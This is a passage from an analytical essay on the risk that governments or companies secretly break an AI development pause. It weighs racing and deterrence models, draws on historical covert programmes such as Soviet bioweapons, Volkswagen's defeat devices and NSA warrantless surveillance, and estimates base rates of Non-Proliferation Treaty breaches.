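Roussel and colleagues also describe "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The laggard would then be more likely to cheat. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, implies that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A hostile laggard that is close behind may therefore be the most tempted to cheat.

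The inequality leaves out other things too. By the time a cheater is discovered, it may be so far ahead that it can ignore the penalty. An actor can also leave an agreement openly, as companies have done with their own policies. And a president facing an election, or a chief executive who needs to raise money, may value a lead differently from the country or the shareholders.

### Losing control harms the cheater

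Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing defeats itself. A state that thinks superintelligence is worth racing for must believe that superintelligence could overwhelm a great power's armed forces. Losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. An advantage that large would also probably require very rapid improvement, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. In the inequality, V can't be enormous unless L is too, and r tends to rise with w.

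They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a mutual race gives each side 1. As they describe the game, a lone racer should get 2 and the other side 0 (their table swaps these values, which would contradict the description). A state with these payoffs should keep its promise if it is more than about 11% confident that the other side is keeping its own, so even poor verification could be good enough.

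This result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If it is 9 instead of 2, the required confidence rises to 50%. If it is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no level of confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman show the limits of their argument with an example in which the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

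The argument is strong only against a leader who takes loss of control seriously. Katzke and Futerman warn that even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy by giving a few people overwhelming power, but this may not deter the people deciding whether to cheat, since they might be the ones who would hold that power.

Some evidence suggests that at least one developer sees its situation as a trust dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is only a prediction about its own behaviour, and it is easy to make while no such verification exists.

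A secret lead may also be worth less than it seems, because spies could copy the model. The cheater would then bear all the risk but share the benefits with rivals. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival that discovers a secret programme could attack it. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. Its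 rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to threaten the project before it succeeds.

Possible attacks range from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Any of these would raise S, the penalty for getting caught, perhaps enormously. But S is multiplied by d, and a state can't sabotage a programme it hasn't found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, stresses that rivals who found a programme would also have to be able to stop it in time.

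Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible between nuclear powers. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Covert sabotage is a milder option, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could make it infeasible, which would leave only the threat of physical attack and make the situation dangerously unstable.

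Supporters have a partial answer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures, which could include letting each side monitor the other, could turn this impulse into deterrence. Without such measures, the threat of sabotage gives a government another reason to hide its programme. The threat then raises S but lowers d, and the net effect depends on how well the programme is hidden.

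Research into why arms control is rare found that inspections revealing enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman draw on this research but expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Their reasoning is less convincing for AI R&D automation, which leading companies have built into their everyday work.

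### Governments and companies compared

Most of these models concern states. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that governments guide their companies' choices. The same inequality applies to a company, but almost every term in it changes.

| Term | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of the lead | Military and political power, or avoiding domination by a rival | Revenue, investment and influence over the technology |
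| w, added chance of winning it | Small without top researchers, models and chips | Large for a company already near the front |
| r, added chance of losing control | Higher if secrecy keeps out independent critics | Higher if the project bypasses the company's own safety staff |
| L, cost of losing control | Potentially the state's survival | Bankruptcy for shareholders; potentially far worse for everyone, executives included |
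| S, penalty if caught | Sanctions, a renewed race or sabotage | Fines, lawsuits and the loss of staff and customers |
| d, detection probability | Lower through secrecy laws and closed sites, but foreign spies are looking | Higher where staff can leave and auditors can ask questions |

A company can't lose more than it owns, so its financial losses stop at bankruptcy, however much harm falls on others. A board that thinks only about shareholders would therefore underestimate L, though executives who take the danger seriously have a personal reason not to.

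Liability is a weak deterrent if the only penalty is a fixed fine as small as California's. Investors may be a stronger one. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued over false statements in its filings, and Anthropic's filings now include statements about its self-improvement threshold. But investors also reward companies for being ahead, so they raise V as well as S.

Staff may be the strongest restraint on a company. A secret project needs skilled people, many of whom could leave for a competitor, and some of whom joined because they worry about AI safety. A government can imprison people who reveal secrets, which a company can't do. A government bound by a treaty would probably be more tempted to cheat than a company bound by a statute, unless the government feared losing control or provoking an attack.

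A government could also ask a leading company to continue in secret during a pause. The company would supply the researchers and models, which would raise w. The government would supply the secrecy, which would lower d, and could promise not to prosecute, which would remove much of S. Continuing together would be more tempting than continuing alone would be for either of them, and a law that only the same government enforces would do little to prevent it.

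## Programmes that overrode stated rules or ethical advice

Governments and companies have secretly done work that was forbidden or fiercely contested, and court papers, official inquiries and scholarly histories show how they did it. The five cases below are all failures of restraint, so they can show how such programmes work but not how common they are.

The people in charge overrode rules or advice in three ways. Some covertly broke a rule that clearly bound them. Others rejected non-binding advice, which may be unwise or immoral but breaks no promise. In other cases, officials secretly reinterpreted a rule so that the work counted as legal.

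### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it in April 1972 and was violating it when it came into force in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Union had decided at the end of 1971, a few months before signing, to expand its programme massively. American and Soviet negotiators had also removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the original British draft.

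The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites under the defence, agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Seven or eight of the plants could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, attributes the programme's expansion mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, faced officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Arguing that the United States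 was secretly developing biological weapons helped both men.

President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and journalists watched as the Army destroyed its stocks. When the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued, although Zilinskas thinks its senior officials must have known better. Until mid-1971, American agencies had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Many people in the Soviet programme may sincerely have believed that the Americans were cheating, but the belief also gave the programme's promoters a good way to get funding.

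Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but very few understood all of it. The government classified it more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Even managers at Biopreparat did not learn how the leadership made its decisions.

Western governments were suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Moscow blamed on bad meat. They got an inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but the officers who ran it kept their jobs, and later that year Britain and the United States said that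 it was still going. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

The Soviet programme is the clearest covert breach of the five. The Soviet Union could have refused to sign the convention, or left it with three months' notice. Instead it stayed in and cheated, which let it keep benefiting from the other members' restraint.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen broke a binding rule for commercial reasons. US law requires new cars to meet limits on nitrogen oxides and forbids "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen described its conduct in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

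In 2006, Volkswagen managers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American emissions limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the driving pattern of the official test. The car ran cleanly during a test, but on the road it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated on its larger engines partly to save boot space, because running cleanly all the time would have required a bigger tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid.

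Some Volkswagen engineers objected in the autumn of 2006 and went to the head of engine development, who told them to continue and not to get caught. The team argued about it again in 2007, with the same result. In 2012, engineers investigating broken exhaust parts suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. To fix the problem, the engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed this change in customers' cars and described it as an improvement.

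The statement gives no total for the people who knew, but there must have been dozens, since it describes six supervisors, their engineers and staff at an outside engineering company, IAV. IAV later agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

Researchers at West Virginia University, rather than any of these people, exposed the scheme in 2014. They drove three of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment, and two far exceeded the limit. Volkswagen then gave California's regulators false explanations for more than a year. After the regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models, an employee disobeyed instructions and told them the truth in August 2015. By then Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States over roughly seven years. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted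 thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

### Experiments on people

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg gave their verdict on 23 defendants, most of them doctors, charged with murder and torture in the name of medical science. Their judgment included ten principles for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. Shuster's *Fifty Years Later* quotes the first: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

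The US government sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996). Most used very low doses of radioactive tracers, but some were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without telling them what it was.

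Officials wanted to know how much radiation their own workers could tolerate, and later how soldiers might survive an atomic war. They also wanted to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* cites a note from the following month that narrowed the order to experiments that deliberately introduced material into the body, for which consent mattered most.

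The Pentagon adopted a version of the Nuremberg Code on 26 February 1953, when Defence Secretary Charles Wilson sent a memorandum to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), required written consent from volunteers in research on defence against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It was top secret and, according to *Wilson Memorandum*, an encyclopedia entry, remained classified until August 1975, so volunteers were not allowed to read the rule and could hardly appeal to it.

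The Army issued its own guidelines that June. They required the Secretary of the Army to approve projects but did not specify which kinds of experiment needed approval. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993) cites an argument that this "loophole" allowed "selective compliance".

MKULTRA, the CIA's search for drugs and techniques to control people's minds, began less than seven weeks after Wilson signed his memorandum. Officials feared that the Soviet Union, China and North Korea had learned to brainwash prisoners. CIA staff and contractors gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it, including Frank Olson, an Army scientist who days later fell to his death from a hotel window. The programme used about 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and companies, some of which did not know who was paying. In 1957 the agency's inspector general advised hiding the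 programme from the American public as well as from enemies, because news that the CIA was engaging in "unethical and illicit activities" would have serious political and diplomatic repercussions.

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had most of the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973. A presidential commission and a Senate committee exposed the drug tests in 1975, after press reports of other CIA abuses. More details emerged in 1977 from misfiled financial records. Some of the radiation experiments became public earlier than others. Researchers had published many of the tracer studies in medical journals, and a congressional report described some of the worst experiments in 1986. Most Americans heard of the plutonium injections only in 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* named five of the patients.

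These programmes do not fit a single pattern. A military experiment that fell under Wilson's memorandum and ignored it broke a binding rule. The Army's guidelines, however, were vague enough to let officials decide privately that a project needed no approval. The CIA's drugging of strangers was hardly lawful, even though the memorandum did not cover the agency and the Nuremberg Code was not an American statute. The CIA's own inspector general plainly did not think it was lawful.

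### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, with about 125,000 people working on it at the peak. Most did not know what they were making. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

In March 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the military head of the atomic bomb project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year, it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes how he then left Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the American one. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

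Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a thick file of spying allegations against him. Rotblat easily refuted them, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone his reason for going, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

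Other scientists tried to influence the decision from inside. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four leading physicists advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition urging restraint, but it never reached President Truman. The public learned of the bomb in August, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Most of the Franck Report became public the following year.

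The hydrogen bomb had more powerful opponents. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build one. All eight members present advised against it. Six said the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join the United States in renouncing it. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

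Truman overrode the committee's advice on 31 January 1950. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and decided to go ahead when they said yes. He announced the decision the same day, but the committee's reasons stayed classified until the 1970s.

Truman's fear was better founded than the Soviet claims about American biological weapons. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Neither decision broke a rule, since the advisers had no authority to block it. But secrecy affected both decisions by keeping the objections from people who might have agreed with them.

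### Surveillance without warrants

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the US government to get a warrant from a special court before monitoring communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct such monitoring without a warrant. The agency intercepted the international calls and emails of terrorism suspects and collected bulk records of who had contacted whom.

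The Inspectors General of the Justice Department, Defense Department, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) investigated the programme on the orders of Congress. They found that the Vice President's lawyer, David Addington, had drafted the first authorisation. Four weeks after the programme began, John Yoo, a mid-ranking Justice Department lawyer, wrote the first opinion that directly addressed its legality. He argued that FISA "cannot restrict the President's ability to engage in warrantless searches" that protect national security.

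Nobody in a position to correct Yoo could see his work. His direct superior did not know the programme existed, and Addington refused to show Yoo's opinion to the NSA's lawyers and inspector general. In the NSA Inspector General's leaked draft report, the inspector general at the time calls it "strange" that the agency had to run a legally doubtful programme "without being told the underpinning legal theory".

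Within 30 days, the White House and the NSA had cleared 190 people to know about the programme, and by January 2007 they had cleared 3,033. About 2,900 of these people worked at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, but only 64 worked at the Justice Department and 14 at the surveillance court. The NSA's inspector general had to wait ten months for clearance.

Yoo left in May 2003, and his successor on the programme, Patrick Philbin, noticed that Yoo's legal theory ignored a clause in FISA that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. That clause makes it hard to argue that the act does not apply in wartime. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme as legal. Two White House officials went to the hospital where Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care and asked him to sign, but he refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway.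 The head of the FBI and several senior Justice Department officials considered resigning, and eight days later Bush changed the programme. That July the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect bulk internet records under a court order instead.

*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, four years and two months after it began. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that revealed more.

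Lawyers still dispute whether this secret reinterpretation of the law was also a breach of it. Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department's legal review, rejected Yoo's reasoning but concluded that Congress had permitted much of the surveillance when it authorised military force in 2001.

The case also weakens the argument that people who can rewrite a rule have little need to break it in secret. In September 2001 a US House committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment to FISA that would have allowed surveillance without a court order. The inspectors general could not find out why the government did not pursue the amendment. Officials later said a public debate would have alerted the targets of the surveillance.

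| Case | Pattern | Who knew | How long it stayed secret | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Broke a binding rule | Tens of thousands knew a part, very few the whole | 14 years after the treaty came into force | A defector |
| Volkswagen | Broke a binding rule | At least dozens | About 7 years of sales | Road tests, then a confession |
| Radiation experiments | Mixed | Unknown | Up to 48 years for the plutonium patients' names | Congress and a newspaper |
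| MKULTRA | Mostly broke binding rules | Unknown; about 80 institutions took part | 22 years | Official inquiries |
| Atomic bomb | Overrode advice | About 125,000 workers, most ignorant of its purpose | About 3 years | The government used it |
| Hydrogen bomb | Overrode advice | A small circle knew the advice | Decision announced at once; advice secret for over 20 years | Declassification |
| NSA surveillance | Reinterpreted a rule in secret | 3,033 by 2007 | 4 years for the first part | A newspaper |

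### The recurring mechanism and how far it applies to AI

Decision-makers feared a rival in most of these cases, but only the Soviet programme rested on the belief that a rival was breaking the same rule. Truman feared that the Soviet Union would build a weapon that no treaty banned, and Bush feared another attack. Volkswagen wanted to enter a market and had no enemy to fear. In every case, the decision-makers believed that following the rule or the advice would lead to a loss they could not accept.

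This carries over easily to AI. AI companies already cite careless competitors as a reason to keep going. During a pause, each side would see the other's data centres still running and have to trust that they were only serving customers. The health minister's visit in 1972 suggests that opening a site may not be enough, because a suspicious visitor can always assume that the work has moved elsewhere. Unlike weapons laboratories, AI companies sell their models, so rivals can test them, but those tests reveal nothing about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

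Compartments, which limit each person to the part of a project they need to know about, would probably work well in a classified AI programme at a closed site. They would be harder to introduce in a company where researchers share code and compute and often leave for competitors. Automation could make this easier, because a laboratory whose agents did most of the research might need far fewer people than the thousands of cleared staff the NSA needed, and so have fewer potential objectors. That change is only partial so far, since today's agents still need people to set directions and check results.

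Compartments also make mistakes more likely. An NSA investigation found that two early violations of Bush's authorisation happened largely because so few people were allowed to read it. Yoo's error lasted until a second lawyer saw his work. In a secret AI project, the people left out could include the safety researchers most likely to notice that a model was becoming hard to control.

Giving objectors access to a programme is not always enough to change it. Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what was wrong and said so, but they had no power over the people they told. The Justice Department officials got changes in 2004 because the White House wanted their signatures and could not easily withstand their resignations. An embedded evaluator at an AI company who can only write a report is more like the engineers, unless a regulator or the public is likely to act on the report.

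Secret legal opinions may be the part of the mechanism that applies best to AI, because current safety commitments leave much to interpretation. A manager who wanted a new model to count as below a threshold, or as exempt from Anthropic's 14-day wait, could get that interpretation from one friendly colleague without lying. Governments would have even more room for interpretation if an AI treaty exempted defensive work. Since Putin came to power, Russian officials have claimed that the Soviet biological programme was purely defensive.

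The remedy is for someone independent to read the interpretation as well as the rule. Publishing the interpretation would be best, but even having a second lawyer read it made a difference at the Justice Department.

A model like the inequality for cheating treats the choice as a single decision, which makes momentum the hardest part to see. People in these programmes decided repeatedly, and each time they had more to hide. In April 2014, Volkswagen staff showed a supervisor what the company might have to pay if regulators found the software. Supervisors kept hiding it for another sixteen months. A large penalty discourages people from starting to cheat, but it also discourages those who have already started from confessing. A law on AI development could reduce this problem by treating a company much more leniently if it reports its own breach early.

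AI programmes may be physically easier to stop than weapons programmes. Converting the Soviet plants to civilian work took years and foreign money. A company can move its chips from a forbidden training run to serving customers very quickly, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a major run without collapsing. But a company could switch the chips back just as quickly, so stopping a run would be weaker evidence of a lasting change than converting a weapons plant.

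The analogy to AI is weakest on timing. Most of these secrets lasted for years because there was little need to use the results quickly. The Soviet Union could keep its weapons in storage, and Volkswagen could keep selling cars that cheated emissions tests in the same way. A secret effort to build self-improving AI might gain a decisive lead or lose control of a model within months. Exposure after four years, as with the NSA's programme, would then come too late to prevent either.

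## Programmes that stopped, and how common secret breaches have been

Governments that give up a weapon, or decide not to build one, leave historians much less evidence than exposed programmes, which produce court papers and official inquiries. Anyone estimating how often states cheat therefore has to search specifically for cases of restraint.

### Germ weapons given up, and a few grams kept

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before a treaty banning them opened for signature. The promise was fairly easy to keep because the weapons were worth little to him. Their effects were hard to predict or control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the text of his decision, shows that he kept chemical weapons as a deterrent. According to the State Department's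 historians, the announcement was also a way to get the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

The CIA did not fully comply with Nixon's order. The Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland held a small stock of germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) for the agency. Nixon extended the order to toxins in February 1970, and the Pentagon told the laboratories to list everything they had. Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, moved the agency's shellfish toxin to a CIA storeroom in Washington. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the storeroom also held poisons that officials considered exempt from the order because they did not intend them as general weapons of war.

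In 1975, during wider investigations of the agency, the CIA searched its laboratories and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Staff who knew the project had believed the stock was gone, but nobody could find a record of its destruction. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, held public hearings that September, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Gordon told the committee that nobody had ever informed him of an order from the CIA's leadership to destroy the stock.

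This breach was tiny compared with the arsenal the Army destroyed, and it is a poor reason to doubt Nixon's sincerity. But it lasted five years, and inspectors checking the Army's laboratories would have missed it because the toxin was no longer there.

### Bombs that Sweden and South Africa gave up

By 1968 Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968* (Jonter, 2010). That year it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and abandoned the work. Non-nuclear members of the NPT promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

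Jonter attributes the decision to pressures including public opposition, American efforts to discourage a Swedish bomb and stronger international norms. Keeping a military option open also conflicted with Sweden's plans for civilian nuclear power. The treaty's inspections explain little, since Sweden made its choice before they began.

Sweden has kept its promise for more than half a century, but some of its reasons for doing so are weakening. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in January gave new momentum to a debate about nuclear deterrence in Northern Europe. The article cited the unpredictability of American security policy, and Sweden now relies on the United States for nuclear protection.

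South Africa went further than Sweden, building six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh in the 1980s. It had not yet joined the NPT, so this did not breach the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed in February 1990, according to NTI, a non-profit that tracks weapons programmes. By then the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) also links the decision to the political changes that ended white minority rule.

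South Africa built and dismantled its nuclear bombs in secret. It joined the NPT in 1991. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors who arrived that November found about 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and suspected that some of it came from weapons. The African National Congress, which was about to contest the country's first democratic election, pressed for full disclosure. President de Klerk did not admit to the bombs until March 1993.

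Officials had destroyed many of the programme's records, which then made it difficult to prove that it had ended. South African History Online says inspectors worked through thousands of pages of other documents, and the IAEA did not confirm the dismantlement until August 1994. An AI company that deleted a forbidden model and its training logs would have the same trouble showing that it had stopped.

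### A pause that allowed preparation

The closest precedent for a pause in AI development is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspectors and no binding agreement, but they could detect each other's large tests from a distance.

Neither superpower urgently needed more nuclear tests at first. The US State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* judged that the Soviet Union would find further testing desirable but had no "overriding requirement" for it. The Berlin crisis followed, and on 1 September 1961, with about a day's notice, the Soviet Union began an extensive series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history.

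The Soviet Union must have prepared such a series while the moratorium was still in force. *For British eyes only* cites Solly Zuckerman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry, as saying that weapons experts in both superpowers had used the pause to plan their largest test programmes. Time magazine reported that President Kennedy wanted any new agreement to include inspection of test preparations.

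The moratorium banned testing but not planning, and the Soviet Union ended it openly, so this was not a covert breach. The pause still favoured whoever had prepared best. An AI agreement that banned only large training runs would have the same weakness, because companies could spend the pause designing the next run and buying chips for it.

In all of these cases, leaders gave up something they had come to value little or could take up again later. None gave up a weapon they thought would decide a contest with a rival, which is how some governments and companies now think about self-improving AI. The cases therefore give only limited reason for optimism about AI programmes.

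### Counting breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of comparable cases. Estimating one for covert breaches requires a list of breaches and a list of the states that could have committed them. The NPT is the best source for both, because nearly every country has joined it and the IAEA publishes its findings.

*IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by a former head of IAEA inspections for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes eight breaches that the agency's director reported to its board. The count should also include Taiwan, which shut down its secret weapons work under American pressure in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists defected.

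| State | What it hid | How this came to light | Evidence that it wanted a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A weapons programme | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Strong |
| North Korea | Plutonium production | Inspectors found inconsistencies in 1992 | Strong; it tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Over a decade of work on uranium enrichment | Its own announcement in 2003 | Strong |
| Iran | Enrichment and other nuclear work | An exile group in 2002 | Credible but disputed |
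| Syria | A probable reactor | An Israeli air strike in 2007 | Credible but disputed |
| Taiwan | Work towards plutonium for weapons | A defector | Credible; no IAEA finding |
| Romania | A small plutonium-related experiment | A new government reported it in 1992 | Weak |
| South Korea | Laboratory experiments, some with milligrams of uranium | Its own declaration in 2004 | Weak |
| Egypt | Nuclear material and facilities | IAEA analysis in 2004 | Weak |

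Iran is the most contested case. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005 and again in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) judged that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. MyJoyOnline reports that American intelligence agencies and the IAEA have long believed this was a weapons programme, which Iran halted in 2003, but Iran denies ever having sought nuclear weapons. The IAEA concluded that the bombed building in Syria was very likely a reactor, but its purpose has to be inferred.

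A narrow count therefore gives three states, adding the credible cases gives six, and a broad count gives all nine. Historians might add one or two more, such as Yugoslavia.

The breach rate depends even more on which countries are counted. More than 190 countries have joined the NPT and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Excluding the five recognised nuclear powers leaves about 186 members. Most of those never had the means to build a bomb or much reason to want one, so the compliance of a country like Luxembourg is no guide to what a frightened great power would do.

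A better denominator would include only states with both the capacity and a strong motive. No agreed list exists, but *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) offers a rough substitute, identifying 31 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons. Removing the five recognised nuclear powers, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, leaves 23.

| Count | Breaches | Share of about 186 non-nuclear members | Share of the 23 that explored weapons |
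|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 1.6% | 13% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.2% | 26% |
| Broad | 9 | 4.8% | 39% |

The same history can support a rate below 2% or one close to 40%. Some of the 23, including Sweden, had lost interest in weapons by the time they joined the treaty, which makes the rate too low for strongly motivated states. Others are on Bleek's list partly because someone caught them cheating, which makes it too high. Using only the 16 or 17 countries that launched a full weapons programme (published summaries of Bleek's paper differ on the number) would be circular, because launching a programme while in the treaty is itself the breach.

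Researchers have tried to separate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect from the motives of the countries that join it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compared members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a non-member 6.65%.

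That is decent but not conclusive evidence that formal promises restrain states, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide that aim, and no statistical model can match countries on a motive they conceal. Of the 13 studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed or insignificant results.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it is closer to a weakly verified AI agreement. The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale, and South Africa developed biological weapons in the 1980s despite being a member. Iraq is a borderline case because it built its arsenal after signing the convention but before ratifying it in 1991. That makes two or three violators out of nearly 190 members, or under 2%. If only 10 to 20 members have had both the skill to make biological weapons and a serious military interest in them,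 which is a guess, the rate among those members is between 10% and 30%. The United States also accuses Russia and North Korea of running biological weapons programmes today, and both deny it.

### Hidden breaches and forgotten temptations

These counts leave out breaches that nobody discovered, so the rates are too low. The way the known cases surfaced suggests there could be several more. Of the eight that UNIDIR describes, the IAEA's own checks first exposed only North Korea's and Egypt's. The other six were discovered because of a war, an air strike, an exile group or a government's decision to confess. Iraq did some of its secret work next to buildings that inspectors visited.

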